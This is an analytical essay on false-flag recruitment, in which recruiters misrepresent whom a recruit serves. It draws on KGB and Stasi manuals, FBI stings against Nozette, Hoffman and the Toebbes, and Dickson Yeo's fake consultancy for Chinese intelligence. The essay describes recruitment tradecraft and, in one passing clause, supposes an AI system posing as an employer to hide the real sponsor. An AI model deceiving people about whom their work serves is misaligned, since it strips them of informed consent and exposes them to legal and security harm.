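# False-flag recruitment and fake consultancies that hide whom the recruit serves

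## What it means to recruit someone under a false flag

False-flag recruitment means recruiting someone by misrepresenting the sponsor, the party that the person's work really serves. A clerk who passes papers to a man she takes for a French diplomat is working for Moscow if Moscow employs him. The name comes from warships that flew another country's colours to get close to an enemy. Soviet and East German intelligence officers wrote training material on the method during the Cold War. More recently, recruiters have posed as consultancies, think tanks and headhunters and offered what looks like ordinary paid work.

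The recruit is the person whose cooperation the recruiter obtains. The CIA's public *Spy Speak Glossary* uses "agent" or "asset" for this person. A handler directs the recruit and receives what the recruit provides, and may or may not have made the first approach. The cover story is the false account of who is asking and why. An intermediary, or "cut-out" in intelligence usage, stands between the sponsor and the recruit so that nobody can trace one to the other.

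A front company exists to hide its sponsor. A U.S. Senate committee that investigated American intelligence agencies in the 1970s described two kinds in the glossary of its 1976 report: "notionals," which existed only on paper and served as the apparent employers of intelligence personnel, and "proprietaries," which could do actual business while an intelligence service secretly controlled them.

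An unwitting recruit does not know that the work serves the hidden sponsor, but official definitions differ on how much else the recruit knows. Mark L. Reagan's glossary for the US Department of Defense, *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), collects several of them. Most describe a person who believes they are cooperating with one country's intelligence service but is actually cooperating with another's. This recruit knows they are spying and is wrong only about which country they are spying for. A broader definition, from a 2008 military lexicon, covers anyone who thinks they work for one "entity" but actually works for another. Because an entity can be a consulting firm, this definition includes people who believe they have found a part-time job and don't know that any government is involved. It fits the recent cases better, but it groups very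 different people under one term.

### Four things a recruiter can lie about

A recruiter can lie about who they are, whom they serve, what the work is, and what it is for. These lies tend to occur together, but considering them separately shows how each affects the agreement between recruiter and recruit.

Suppose a retired naval officer gets a message from Anna Berg, an analyst at a shipping consultancy in Rotterdam. She offers him a fee for a ten-page paper on how container terminals cope when too many ships arrive at once. She says her client is a port operator that plans to expand.

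Suppose first that only her name is false, because a former client harassed her and she now works under a pseudonym. She has deceived the officer, but he is still doing the work he agreed to do, for the people he agreed to serve. Most people in his place would be irritated but would still keep the fee.

Now suppose her name is real but the port operator is imaginary. A foreign government ordered the study, and it wants the study for the reason she gave, the expansion of a port. The paper and its use are unchanged, but the officer agreed to sell his knowledge to a company and is selling it to a state, possibly one he spent his career preparing to fight. Because he doesn't know this, he can't refuse on that ground, ask his old service whether he may accept, or report the approach. The lie about whom he is working for makes this a false-flag recruitment.

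A recruiter can lie about the purpose of the work while telling the truth about the sponsor. Berg tells the officer, truthfully, that she works for the foreign government's transport ministry. She adds, falsely, that the ministry wants to shorten the queues at its own terminals. In fact, that government's military planners want to know which of his country's ports would jam first in a war. The officer has agreed to help the government with trade but is helping it plan for war. Still, he knows who is paying him, and could have wondered why a transport ministry needed a naval officer. A recruit who knows the sponsor can guess at the purpose, which is one reason recruiters find it so useful to lie about the sponsor. Doing so removes the fact that would make their other lies look odd.

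Finally, the task may be a pretence. Berg ordered the paper on terminals as a trial report, which is a paid first paper, usually harmless, that tests a candidate's access and willingness. She has no use for the paper itself, but wants to see whether the officer draws on friends who are still serving and whether he balks when she asks for something less public. When he sends the file, he thinks he has finished the job and doesn't know that she was assessing him for a different one.

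The Senate committee drew part of this distinction in its definition of an interview. It wrote that the people an intelligence officer interviews know that they are giving information, but often do not know the interviewer's "true connection or purposes".

### Borrowed flags and invented ones

A recruiter who hides the sponsor can claim to serve a real party, which is a borrowed flag, or a made-up one, which is an invented flag. Duane Clarridge, a former CIA officer whose memoir Reagan quotes, wrote that Israeli officers often impersonated CIA officers when they tried to recruit Arabs. An invented flag is a firm, institute or movement that exists only in the recruiter's account. A recruiter can also combine the two. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean working for Chinese intelligence, collected résumés through a fake consulting company which, according to the US Justice Department, had the same name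 as a prominent American consulting firm.

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, taught its officers to use both real and invented organisations as false flags. The Interpreter's *Notes on False Flags in US Institutions in North Africa* (2018) summarise and partly translate a secret KGB manual of 1988 on recruiting staff at American offices in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia. The manual describes the French company Alstom as a suitable flag for approaching economic officials at a US embassy, since Alstom competed with American firms across Africa. It suggests that a recruiter from a party friendly to Egypt, Saudi Arabia or Iraq could claim to work for that country's intelligence service. If no real organisation fitted, the officer could make one up. Either way, the flag was meant to match the recruiter's profession or social position, so that the recruiter would play the part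 with confidence.

A recruiter who falsely claims to work for a real government or organization benefits from its existing reputation, including any trust or fear people attach to its name. The risk is that someone can ask the real party about the recruiter. An invented firm has no head office that might deny knowing the recruiter, but it also has no past clients or former employees, so the recruiter must fabricate them or hope that nobody looks.

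False-flag recruitment can also harm the party whose name the recruiter borrows. In *When States Pretend to Be Terrorists or Hacktivists in Cyberspace*, Maurer (2017) reserved the term "false flag attack" for cyberattacks in which the attacker poses as an actor who actually exists, because a victim who strikes back will then hit the wrong target. An invented online identity does not have this effect. Recruitment seldom provokes retaliation, but it can cause a similar harm on a smaller scale, because a recruit who reports an approach made under another country's name will accuse the wrong country to the police.

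### Practices that resemble it

The phrase "false flag" more often refers to an attack. ClearanceJobs' *False Flag Attacks Resurface in Cyber Warfare* (2021) describes the usual scheme, in which country X attacks country Z with the tactics and equipment of country Y so that Z blames Y. Maurer's example from the First World War is the British ship Baralong, which flew the American flag while the United States was still at peace with Germany and then fired on a German submarine. Such an attack deceives the victim and onlookers about who acted, while false-flag recruitment deceives the person who acts about whom he serves. The CIA's public glossary covers both in one entry, and they sometimes overlap, as when a man plants a bomb for a group he believes in and the real sponsor wants that group to take the blame. Each can also happen without the other, since a soldier in a staged attack may know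 whom he serves, and a false-flag recruit may spend years writing reports that nobody blames on anyone.

Ordinary cover hides less than a false flag. People who have lunch with an intelligence officer posing as a trade attaché may not realise that he collects secrets, but they know which government he works for and can avoid him for that reason. A recruit deceived by a false flag cannot refuse on the basis of the country involved. Official vocabulary does not separate the two very well. The Senate committee defined cover as a guise that conceals both the affiliation of personnel and the "true sponsorship of their activities", which makes a false flag one variety of cover.

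Job scams look much like false-flag recruitment, with a flattering message, an unknown firm and generous pay for light work. The scammer uses the job as bait to get the victim's money or identity documents, while a false-flag recruiter wants the work, or the person who can do it, and normally pays. Some schemes fall between the two, such as when fraudsters hire people to forward parcels or payments for what appears to be a logistics company. These people do real work without knowing that it is for a criminal gang. On the broader definition, this is false-flag recruitment with a criminal sponsor, and there seems to be no good reason to exclude it.

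A recruitment is a false-flag one when the recruiter gives the recruit a false belief about the sponsor, however many intermediaries are involved. Headhunters routinely withhold a client's name until the second or third conversation, but they have told the candidate nothing false. The candidate knows there is a client, can ask who it is, and can walk away if no answer comes. Similarly, a spy who has volunteered to a foreign service may deal only with a cut-out and still know which government receives the reports.

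Police and counterintelligence officers also recruit under false flags when they run a sting, posing as a foreign service to catch someone willing to spy. Reagan includes this as a variant of the method. The target believes the recruiters serve a hostile power, but they serve the target's own government. The officers name a foreign power openly to find out whether the target will agree to work for it, whereas a hostile service that hides behind a friendly name does so to avoid asking that question.

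### Why recruiters hide the sponsor

The most obvious reason to recruit someone under a false flag is that they are loyal to somebody else. The MfS's *Wörterbuch der politisch-operativen Arbeit* (1985), a secret dictionary for officers of the East German Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, has an entry for *Fremde Flagge*, "foreign flag". It describes a method of deceiving the candidate about the socialist side of the relationship. This allowed the Stasi to recruit people with settled anti-communist views and firm ties to their own political system. The officer was to fit the flag, and the effort behind it, to the candidate's personality. With a suitable flag, the candidate's existing convictions became a reason to help. In Spyscape's *False Flags*, Jack Barsky, who spied for the KGB in the United States, says that right-wing radicals passed information to the Soviets in the belief that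 they were helping a Western ally such as Israel.

People who are loyal to their own side usually dislike the sponsor, but not always. According to the KGB text, officials at American missions had strict instructions to avoid contact with Soviet staff beyond their duties. Many refused such contact because of the rules and fear of punishment, even when they had nothing against the Soviet Union. For someone with a security clearance (official permission to see classified information), a paid relationship with a hostile service carries the risk of prison. A false commercial flag hides that risk along with the sponsor, because a consulting fee from a European firm looks like a side income.

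The remaining motive is to limit the damage if something goes wrong. One of the KGB manual's cases involves "M", a counterintelligence officer in a North African country, who knew that he worked for the Soviets. M recruited "K", a technical employee at the American consulate, in the name of the local counterintelligence service. According to the manual, local staff tended to accept such requests from their own government as unavoidable. With K's help the KGB carried out an "operational and technical measure", probably the planting of listening devices. The Americans later discovered the hiding places but could not connect them to Soviet intelligence. K feared what the local services would do to him and kept silent about M, so M could go on recruiting.

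The KGB wrote up these cases for its own officers and identified the people in them by letters, so outsiders cannot check them. The cases are good evidence of why officers hid the sponsor, but much weaker evidence of how often this worked. The writers also admitted that KGB stations in the region used false flags very rarely. KGB officers themselves brought in more than 80 per cent of the network's recruits between 1980 and 1983. False-flag work depended on trained local and foreign recruiters, who brought in only 15 per cent and each took two or three years to find and train.

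A service that accepts this expense presumably expects that the recruit would otherwise refuse. The central question about the method is how often that expectation is right, and which kinds of cooperation depend on hiding the sponsor. An anti-communist who thinks he is helping Israel would very likely have turned the Soviets away. The case of "L", an American secretary in the same manual, is less clear. She had money troubles and supplied information to what she thought was a European firm, until the prospect of a profitable marriage ended her interest. She might have taken Soviet money too. A recruit's decision to carry on after learning the truth does not settle the matter, since by then he may have committed a crime and be afraid to stop. The test is whether he would have agreed at the first approach had he known who was asking, and it is the same whether the hidden party is a government,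 a gang or an AI system posing as an employer.

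## Agents who believed they served a different government

Some recruits know they are passing secrets but are wrong about who receives them. Their recruiter doesn't need to disguise the spying as consultancy work, but he does need to give them a reason to break the law for the government he claims to represent. He usually finds out which government the recruit would like to help, or would at least tolerate, and says he works for it.

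Suppose a translator in a West European defence ministry during the Cold War hates communism and thinks her own ministers are too soft on Moscow. She would refuse to help a Soviet officer who introduced himself honestly. If he says he works for the intelligence service of a tougher ally, her anti-communism becomes a reason to hand over a file, and he doesn't have to change her beliefs. She can also tell herself that she is unofficially helping the alliance, which will probably make the second file easier to hand over than the first.

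The officer must claim to serve a government that would plausibly want the material the recruit can reach and not already have it, and must pass for someone who works for that government. Sometimes the best choice is the recruit's own country. The KGB recruited K, a technical employee at an American consulate, through a local counterintelligence officer, and K believed the request came from the local authorities. Callers who pose as their victim's own police or security service rely on the same sense of duty.

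Secrecy makes the lie hard to check. A translator who believes she is spying for an allied government can't ring its embassy to ask whether her contact is genuine, because the call would expose him if he is and confess her spying to a stranger if he isn't. She has to judge him by what he shows her, and an impostor can produce most of it (a false name, a prepaid phone, cash, a hiding place for documents) as easily as a real officer can.

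### Markus Wolf and the false priest

Stasi officers had written instructions to choose a false flag that suited the candidate's personality. Markus Wolf, who ran the Stasi's foreign intelligence division, the HVA, is better known for the related technique of sending men to seduce West German women who had access to secrets. The CIA describes these "Romeo spies" as a cost-effective way to steal secrets. Wolf, quoted in Time, thought he might be remembered in histories of espionage for "perfecting the use of sex in spying".

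One episode in Markus Wolf's 1997 memoir, *Man Without a Face*, comes close to a false-flag case. A strict Catholic from West Germany felt so guilty about living unmarried with her Romeo that the HVA risked losing her. Wolf arranged a sham wedding at which an HVA officer played the priest. Scholars in *Cold War Spy Stories from Eastern Europe* (University of Nebraska Press, 2019) note that he tells the story with more amusement than remorse, since he was, in his own words, running an intelligence agency and not a "lonely-hearts club".

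A sham priest does not by himself make this a false-flag recruitment, because a woman can be wrong about her marriage and still know that East Berlin reads her reports. The wedding resembles a false flag in how the HVA dealt with her objection. Its officers did not try to argue her out of her faith, but supplied someone whose authority her faith already recognised, and he removed the guilt that might have made her stop.

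It is hard to say how much of this happened as Wolf told it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books doubted whether anyone could separate fact from fiction in his case, and Time called the memoir interesting but "fundamentally unrevealing". Wolf had good reason to make his service look ingenious. The Stasi's internal dictionary is better evidence that the service taught its officers to use false flags, because its compilers were writing for colleagues rather than book buyers, but it doesn't show what happened to any particular woman.

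### The Jundallah claim

Perry (2012) reported in his Foreign Policy article *Israeli Spies Claim To Be American* that officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had posed as CIA officers to recruit members of Jundallah, a Sunni extremist group based in Pakistan. The US government held Jundallah responsible for assassinating Iranian officials and killing Iranian women and children. According to Perry's sources, the Israelis carried American passports and plenty of dollars, and they met Jundallah officials in London with American intelligence officers close by.

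Jundallah had no obvious love for the United States, but a Sunni militant could presumably take money from Washington, which had its own quarrel with Tehran, with less shame than from Israel. If the Israelis reasoned this way, they chose to pose as a government the recruits could tolerate. A recruiter has more governments to choose from when recruits need only tolerate the one they think they serve, not admire it.

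Perry relied on two serving intelligence officials' descriptions of a series of memos from the last years of George W. Bush's presidency. One of the two had read the memos. Four retired officers also confirmed to him that the operation had taken place. He named none of the six. The memos dealt with reports from 2007 and 2008 that the CIA was secretly backing Jundallah on White House orders, and concluded that the reports were false. The account calls for care because Israelis posing as Americans would explain those reports and clear the CIA, and the account comes from American intelligence officers. MERIP, a publisher of research on the Middle East, observed at the time that many in the Pentagon and the CIA disliked their Israeli counterparts. Duane Clarridge's remark that Israeli officers often impersonated the CIA when they recruited Arabs makes the claim more believable, but he was also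 a CIA officer.

Mossad did not answer Perry's written and telephoned questions, and he noted that Israel's policy is neither to confirm nor to deny involvement in intelligence operations. After WBUR (2012) interviewed him, a listener complained that the radio programme should have mentioned Israel's denial, and accused Perry of bias because of past ties with Palestinians. A denial reported in a listener's letter is weak evidence, and it would depart from the policy Perry described. The claim remains plausible but unproven.

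If Perry's account is true, it also shows how badly a false-flag operation can harm the country the recruiters claim to serve. One of Perry's sources said that Bush "went absolutely ballistic" when he heard, and that the White House feared the operation was putting Americans at risk. The operation threatened relations with Pakistan, which Iran was pressing to crack down on Jundallah, and risked provoking similar attacks on American personnel.

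### A false Mossad officer in Washington

FBI stings in which undercover employees pose as agents of another government are much better documented, because the employees often record them and lawyers for both sides later argue over the transcripts. These records show what each target asked for before he believed the employees.

Stewart Nozette was a planetary scientist who devised the radar experiment that first suggested ice at the moon's poles. He held security clearances as high as Top Secret between 1989 and 2006. From 1998 to 2008 he consulted for an Israeli state-owned aerospace company, which paid him about $225,000. In January 2009 he pleaded guilty to fraud and tax charges. Prosecutors wrote in the Department of Justice's *Government's Memorandum in Support of Detention Pending Trial* (2009) that he had earlier told a colleague that if the government tried to jail him, he would move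 to Israel or another foreign country and "tell them everything" he knew.

On 3 September 2009 a man telephoned Nozette and met him the same day for lunch at a Washington hotel. The man said that he worked for Mossad and was saying so outright to avoid "any ambiguity later on". The FBI had to be able to show a court whom Nozette thought he was helping, whereas a spy working under a false flag could have stayed vague. Nozette replied that he was "happy to be of assistance". Upstairs in a suite, he said he had known Mossad would turn up one day. He added that he had always assumed the Israeli company was a front, so he thought he was already working for Mossad.

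Nozette asked for very little proof that he was dealing with Mossad. The next day he said he was wary of giving classified information, and told the undercover employee, "I'll show you mine, you show me yours." In the exchanges that prosecutors quoted, he came no closer to demanding credentials. The arrangement for passing messages through a post office box, which he said sounded "kind of Mossad-like", seems to have convinced him. The FBI had set up the box, and anyone who had read a spy novel could have suggested the method.

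Nozette asked for money and an Israeli passport. He preferred cash in amounts under $10,000, which he said banks didn't report. The Department of Justice's *Noted Scientist Pleads Guilty to Attempted Espionage* (2011) gives the rest of the timeline. On 10 September the FBI left $2,000 in the box with a list of questions about American satellites. On 16 September, thirteen days after the first phone call, Nozette left answers that included information classified as Secret. On 1 October he left Top Secret material and the FBI left $9,000. He delivered more on 5 October. At a third meeting on 19 October he said that he had "crossed the Rubicon" and that the $50,000 he had mentioned earlier was probably too low. He reasoned that the satellites had cost the government at least $200 million to develop and that he could in theory charge up to one per cent of that. FBI agents arrested him shortly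 afterwards, 46 days after the first call.

Nozette's lawyers, Tucker and Kiyonaga (2012), argued in *Defendant's Sentencing Memorandum* that the recruitment worked largely because the FBI chose Israel as the false flag. The FBI had interviewed Nozette's colleagues and knew that he was Jewish, that he often spoke of the Holocaust and that his family strongly supported Israel. An officer from China, Iran or Russia, they wrote, would have met a "far more frosty" reception. Because Israel was an American ally, Nozette could tell himself that helping it did the United States no harm. The undercover employee encouraged this thinking by telling him how much the people who worked with the employee's supposed service loved Israel.

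The lawyers also described the preparation for the approach. Agents had followed Nozette regularly for fifteen months without seeing him do anything that looked like spying. FBI behavioural specialists advised the undercover employee to flatter his ego, and the agents bought an expensive bottle of wine as a prop. They knew that he faced prison, had talked of killing himself and was desperate to see a lunar mission through before his sentencing. At the first meeting he said more than once that he would not reveal classified information, and the written answers he brought the next day contained none. By the lawyers' count, the undercover team told him at least eleven times that it wanted only classified or hidden information. In one note, the team warned that the money would depend on better material.

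That is a good argument that the FBI pushed hard, but a weaker one that the false flag alone won Nozette over. His reluctance lasted less than two weeks. He worked out his fee as a percentage of the satellite programme and had told his colleague that another country would also do, so he wasn't acting only from love of Israel. Tucker and Kiyonaga conceded that he took the money, did not report the approach and thought he had been working at least indirectly for Israeli intelligence. They wrote that there was "something for both sides" on whether the FBI had entrapped him, meaning that it had induced a crime he was not already disposed to commit. He pleaded guilty and accepted a sentence of thirteen years.

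### Hoffman and the false Russians

Robert Hoffman retired in November 2011 after twenty years in the US Navy. He had spent much of that time on submarines or working with them, and held security clearances for that work. Alaska Native News reported that the FBI wrote to him after finding that he had spent three weeks in Belarus that year. According to Fox News (2013), the FBI posed as Russian intelligence officers in the letter and asked for his "technical expertise".

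According to the Department of Justice's *Former Sailor Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison for Attempted Espionage*, Hoffman replied that he looked forward to "renewing" a friendship. He wanted help finding a job, or payments in proportion to the risk and effort. He insisted on security and proposed communicating by physical means because he didn't trust electronic ones. Nothing in the department's account suggests that he took precautions against the Russians as well as outsiders, by asking them to show who they were. Nor does anything in it suggest that they ever paid him. In September and October 2012, he left encrypted thumb drives three times in the hollow at the base of a tree in Virginia Beach, with answers that included Secret and Top Secret information.

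His case suggests that a false flag need not appeal to a recruit's loyalties. An American sailor of his generation might have expected to track Russian submarines, and the public accounts describe no affection for Russia. Prosecutors said that he wanted money. To recruit someone like him, an impostor need only claim to represent a government that would pay for what he knows.

Hoffman reported a contact from the supposed Russians to the FBI, as recruits are supposed to do but seldom do in these cases. The appeals court in *US v. Robert Patrick Hoffman, II* (2015) recounted this report and said that an FBI agent told him to send a brief reply. On 8 November he wrote to "Vladimir" that he had run into a problem and couldn't visit the site again until the 18th. He then went back to the site on 17 and 18 November without telling the FBI. The FBI was also posing as Vladimir, so he was withholding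 information from the Bureau in both exchanges. Agents arrested him on 6 December 2012. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to thirty years.

### The signal the Toebbes asked for

Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer for the US Navy, chose which foreign government to approach and demanded far more proof than Nozette or Hoffman did. *Criminal Complaint* (Van Tromp, 2021), the sworn statement of the FBI agent on the case, describes a package of Navy documents that reached a foreign government, identified only as "COUNTRY1", in April 2020. An enclosed letter asked the government to forward the offer to its military intelligence agency. The FBI's attaché in that country obtained the package in December. On December 26, an undercover agent posing as a representative of the country wrote to the sender, whom the FBI knew only as "Alice".

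Alice answered in February 2021. When the agent suggested that a trusted friend could hand over a gift, Alice refused to meet anyone and asked for $100,000 in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. Alice wrote that a sum that large should prove that the correspondent was not an "unwelcome third party" out to make trouble. The agent suggested a drop site instead. Alice objected that others might be watching the site, that banknotes have serial numbers and that a parcel might contain a tracking device. In April the agent offered $10,000 at once and $20,000 for a sample, still at a site the FBI would choose. Alice refused again, because an enemy who had intercepted the first letter would propose the same arrangement.

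Alice then proposed a test that such an enemy should fail. Alice asked the country to display a physical signal in Washington over the Memorial Day weekend, perhaps a flag on its roof, that a tourist could see from the street. The undercover agent agreed and promised a signal inside "our main building". On 29 and 30 May the FBI placed one at a location that Van Tromp describes only as associated with the country. On 31 May Alice confirmed receiving it and, now more confident, admitted to living near Baltimore.

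The FBI paid about $10,000 on 10 June, when it had received only the original package. On 26 June agents watched Toebbe leave a memory card, hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich, at a site in West Virginia while his wife Diana, a teacher, appeared to keep lookout. The card held details of the reactors in Virginia-class submarines, and the FBI paid $20,000 for its password. Toebbe left a second card in July and a third in August, when the FBI paid about $70,000. The three payments came to the $100,000 that Alice had originally named. The first drop came six months after the FBI's first email, and the criminal complaint came more than nine months after that email.

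Toebbe never quite stopped suspecting that his buyer worked for American security forces. In the letter he left in July, he offered 49 more packages of documents at $100,000 each and explained that the price was partly a security measure. American security forces, he wrote, would put up $10,000 or $20,000 to catch someone, but with $100,000 or more, "They may offer it, but they will not deliver such a large amount." He added politely that the buyer's generosity so far was consistent with an attempt to entrap him. The FBI never had to pay $100,000 at once, but four weeks later it paid more than three times the $20,000 he had thought it might put up.

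Toebbe's signal was a better test than anything Nozette or Hoffman tried, because an ordinary impostor could not have faked it. It showed that his correspondent could get an object into a building that the country controlled, and he took this to mean that he was dealing with the country itself. But the FBI could have gained access with that government's help. Toebbe doesn't seem to have considered this, although the government was free to give his letter to the Americans. He had worried much more about who might have intercepted the letter than about what its recipients would do with it. Van Tromp does not explain how the Bureau came to place the signal.

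### What the stings can and cannot measure

None of these men was a typical holder of a security clearance. Toebbe had posted secrets abroad before the FBI heard of him. Nozette had talked about telling foreign governments everything, and the FBI found classified documents in his home. His lawyers said that the documents bore no markings and became classified only after he had downloaded them. Hoffman attracted attention because of where he had travelled. Earl Pitts, an FBI agent whom the Bureau investigated in the 1990s, was even less typical. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*, Moscow's services had paid or set aside more than $224,000 for him between 1987 and 1992. In the false-flag operation it ran against him from August 1995, the Bureau posed as those same services.

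Critics of stings rightly object that operations like these find people who are already willing to spy, and can't show how many others a false flag might win over. A person who hangs up on an agent posing as a Russian leaves no court file, so the public learns only of cases in which the approach worked. Nobody can calculate a success rate without counting the refusals, and a high rate would mean little if the FBI had approached only people it already suspected.

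The stings are more useful on the narrower question of how carefully people check a claimed sponsor once they are willing to help it. Hostile recruiters find or create that willingness by choosing the right flag, so the question matters for their cases too. Nozette was content with a post office box and Hoffman, as far as the published account goes, with a letter. Toebbe, the most suspicious of the three, held up the FBI for months and even wrote out the correct explanation of what was happening to him, but he still accepted a test that the FBI could pass. Three cases are very few, but in each the man had an obvious reason to want to believe: the passport, the job or the five million dollars.

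Nozette's case also limits the objection somewhat. If his lawyers were right, the FBI took a man who was offering public information to a country he liked and, within two weeks, turned him into someone who sold secrets. On that reading, the friendly flag started the conversation, and money and fear of prison supplied much of the remaining pressure. If the prosecutors were right, he had been ready for years and was waiting for someone to ask. The transcripts partly support both accounts, since he refused at first but also said that he had been expecting Mossad.

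The FBI had resources that most impostors lack, including long surveillance of Nozette, behavioural advisers and, for Toebbe, some kind of access to a foreign government's property. The Toebbe sting is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary impostor could do. The Hoffman sting is more worrying because the published account describes little more than a letter, some emails and a hollow tree.

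## The invented employer: Dickson Yeo's consulting firm

Dickson Yeo told the Americans who wrote paid reports for him that the work was for clients in Asia, and nothing in the court record suggests that he ever corrected the story. The men in the FBI's stings, by contrast, knew that they were offering secrets to a government.

Yeo was a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore when he began working for Chinese intelligence. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense* (2020), six pages of facts that he and the prosecutors agreed were true when he pleaded guilty. Yeo was probably the only source for some details, including what happened at his meetings in China. He had good reason to be truthful, since the prosecutors' opinion of him would affect his sentence. But the two sides chose the facts to support a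 single charge and said they had left others out.

### How Chinese intelligence recruited Yeo

In 2015 Yeo travelled to Beijing to give a presentation on Southeast Asian politics. Afterwards, several people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports and information. According to *Dickson Yeo* (2021), a Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs release written by the Internal Security Department, his future handlers had first contacted him on a professional networking site and then invited him to an academic symposium abroad, presumably the Beijing event. He later found Americans in much the same way.

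Yeo came to understand that at least four of these people were intelligence operatives. They used false names but were open about working for the Chinese government, and one told him that he and his boss belonged to the country's main intelligence unit. One of them later asked him to sign a contract with the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Yeo refused but kept working for him and the others. Prosecutors gave no reason for the refusal. Perhaps he didn't want to sign something that could be used as evidence against him, since he evidently had no objection to the work.

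His own recruitment therefore began under a false flag, which his handlers dropped once he was writing for them. He might well have accepted an honest offer. The South China Morning Post's *Singaporean Dickson Yeo gets 14-month prison term in US on China spying* reports that his lawyer, Michelle Peterson, told the sentencing court he had been broke and "floundering in his academic pursuits". She said that he admired China for lifting millions out of poverty, and that its intelligence services showed him more respect than he had received as an academic. She was arguing for a short sentence, but Yeo himself told the judge that he was "sympathetic to China's position", which can't have helped his case, according to the Associated Press' *Singapore man sentenced to prison for spying for China in US*. For someone with these views, the think tanks probably mattered less as a disguise than as an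 easy first step. Writing a paper for a research institute is normal for a doctoral student, and he had taken the money before he had to decide whether to work for spies.

The handlers wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt" (gossip). They asked first about Southeast Asia and later mostly about the United States. In a hotel room in China, one of them told Yeo to find out about the US Department of Commerce, artificial intelligence and the US-China trade war. He met one handler 19 or 20 times and another about 25 times. When he landed in China for these meetings, officials regularly took him out of the customs line and admitted him through a separate office. A handler told him they did this to conceal his identity.

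### A firm with somebody else's name

Around 2018, a handler told Yeo to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs on a job-search website. Yeo gave the company the name of a prominent American firm that works in public and government relations. Applicants could have discovered the fraud by calling the real firm, but the U.S. Department of Justice recorded no sign that any of them did.

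Yeo told American investigators that he received more than 400 résumés, 90 per cent of them from US military and government personnel with security clearances. He passed on the résumés he thought would interest his handlers in Chinese intelligence.

The figures come from Yeo, and prosecutors attributed them to him in the statement. But the U.S. Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Pleads Guilty to Acting in the United States*, a press release from the day of his plea, gives the 90 per cent as fact, as does its later release, *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*. Neither mentions that anyone had counted the résumés. Yeo had no obvious reason to invent the number, although a defendant hoping for credit for his cooperation may not mind if his information sounds important.

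Even an exact figure would reflect the advertisement more than people with clearances in general, because an advertisement for defence analysts will attract people who have worked in defence. The applicants had done nothing unusual, since they had sent a résumé to what looked like a well-known company. Nobody knows how many of them would have written a report or handed over anything they shouldn't have.

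Yeo also searched a professional networking site for people whose job descriptions suggested access to valuable information. Once he had contacted some of them, the site began to suggest others, and he checked the new suggestions almost every day. He described the algorithm as relentless and told investigators that using it felt almost like an addiction. Such sites usually suggest people who have something in common with a user's existing contacts, so each American official he contacted probably made the next one easier to find. Yeo was a student when he did this, whereas the KGB had needed two or three years to find and train each recruiter for false-flag work in North Africa.

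He did some of the work in person. From about January to July 2019 he lived in the Washington area, went to events at think tanks and made contacts at lobbying firms and defence contractors. Much of what people there could have learned about him was true. He was a Singaporean with an academic interest in Asian politics, and the false part of his cover story was the client.

### Three people who wrote for him

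Yeo's handlers advised him to find out whether a possible recruit was unhappy at work, was short of money, had children to support and got on well with him. Prosecutors described three Americans he recruited but identified them only by number.

U.S. Person 1 was a civilian who worked with the Air Force on the F-35B, a version of the American stealth fighter, and held a high-level clearance. Yeo found him on the networking site in or around 2015, about three years before setting up the fake firm. Person 1 confided that he had financial troubles. He wrote a report for Yeo, on a subject that prosecutors did not specify, and also gave him information about the geopolitical implications of Japan's purchase of F-35s. Yeo wrote his own report from that information and sent it to his handlers. Prosecutors said in general terms that Yeo paid his recruits, but they named no sum for Person 1. An Agence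 France-Presse story in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that all three recruits received as much as $2,000, which goes further than the court paper.

U.S. Person 2, an Army officer at the Pentagon, was the only one of the three who had answered the fake firm's advertisement. Yeo contacted him through a social networking app, then met him several times in the United States and built a good rapport. The officer told Yeo that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him. Yeo asked him to write for clients in Korea and other Asian countries, and the officer produced a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Yeo paid at least $2,000 for it into the bank account of the officer's wife. It isn't clear who suggested her account. The arrangement might have made the officer wonder about the client, since a consultancy has no obvious reason to pay an author's wife,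 or it might have been his own way of hiding the income.

Yeo found U.S. Person 3, a State Department employee, on the networking site between 2018 and 2019. U.S. Person 3 confided that he was dissatisfied at work and had money troubles. Yeo paid him $1,000 or $2,000 to write a report about a serving member of the US cabinet. He told Yeo that he was worried about his coming retirement and feared losing his pension if the State Department discovered that he had given Yeo information.

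Prosecutors specified the supposed clients only in the officer's case. For the other two, there is only Yeo's general claim to his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia. The claim was plausible because companies do pay for opinions on how a war or a minister's ambitions might affect their business.

Person 3's fear for his pension shows that he knew, or strongly suspected, that his employer would object to the work even if an ordinary company had ordered it. The false flag let him think of it as a breach of staff rules when he was writing for a foreign intelligence service. How far his ignorance would excuse him is a separate legal question.

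Prosecutors offered the three as examples of "multiple" recruits, so there may have been more. Still, three is a small number for a man who worked at this for four or five years and checked the networking site almost daily. The 400 résumés led to one publicly known recruit, but the advertisement cost very little and an officer at the Pentagon was a valuable recruit.

### The conversation Yeo planned with the officer

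One of the handlers told Yeo to get classified information from Person 2, and promised him more money if he could turn the officer into a permanent source. Yeo flew back to the United States in November 2019 to make the request and to tell the officer that he worked for the Chinese government. Law enforcement stopped him at the airport before the two could speak.

Prosecutors didn't explain why Yeo would give up a cover story that had worked. It was probably because a consultancy can plausibly want an opinion about Afghanistan for a client in Korea, but has no innocent use for classified documents. The officer would have realized from the request alone that he was dealing with a spy, without knowing which country the spy worked for. He might have guessed a worse enemy, or suspected an American sting, as Jonathan Toebbe did. By explaining first, Yeo could at least choose when and how to tell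 him.

A permanent source must also take precautions that someone who thinks he is consulting for a market research firm would not take. He may mention the client to a colleague or declare the fee on a form. Yeo's handlers had told him to use several phones, to change his account on the messaging app WeChat every time he contacted them, and to leave his phone and notebooks behind when he travelled to the United States.

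The officer would also have found it harder to say no by then, because he had taken money, through his wife's account, for a report that had gone to Beijing. He could have told the Army that Yeo had deceived him, but that would have been uncomfortable. There's no evidence that Yeo meant to threaten him. Yeo may have been counting on their friendship and on his own experience, since he had kept working for his handlers after they told him the truth.

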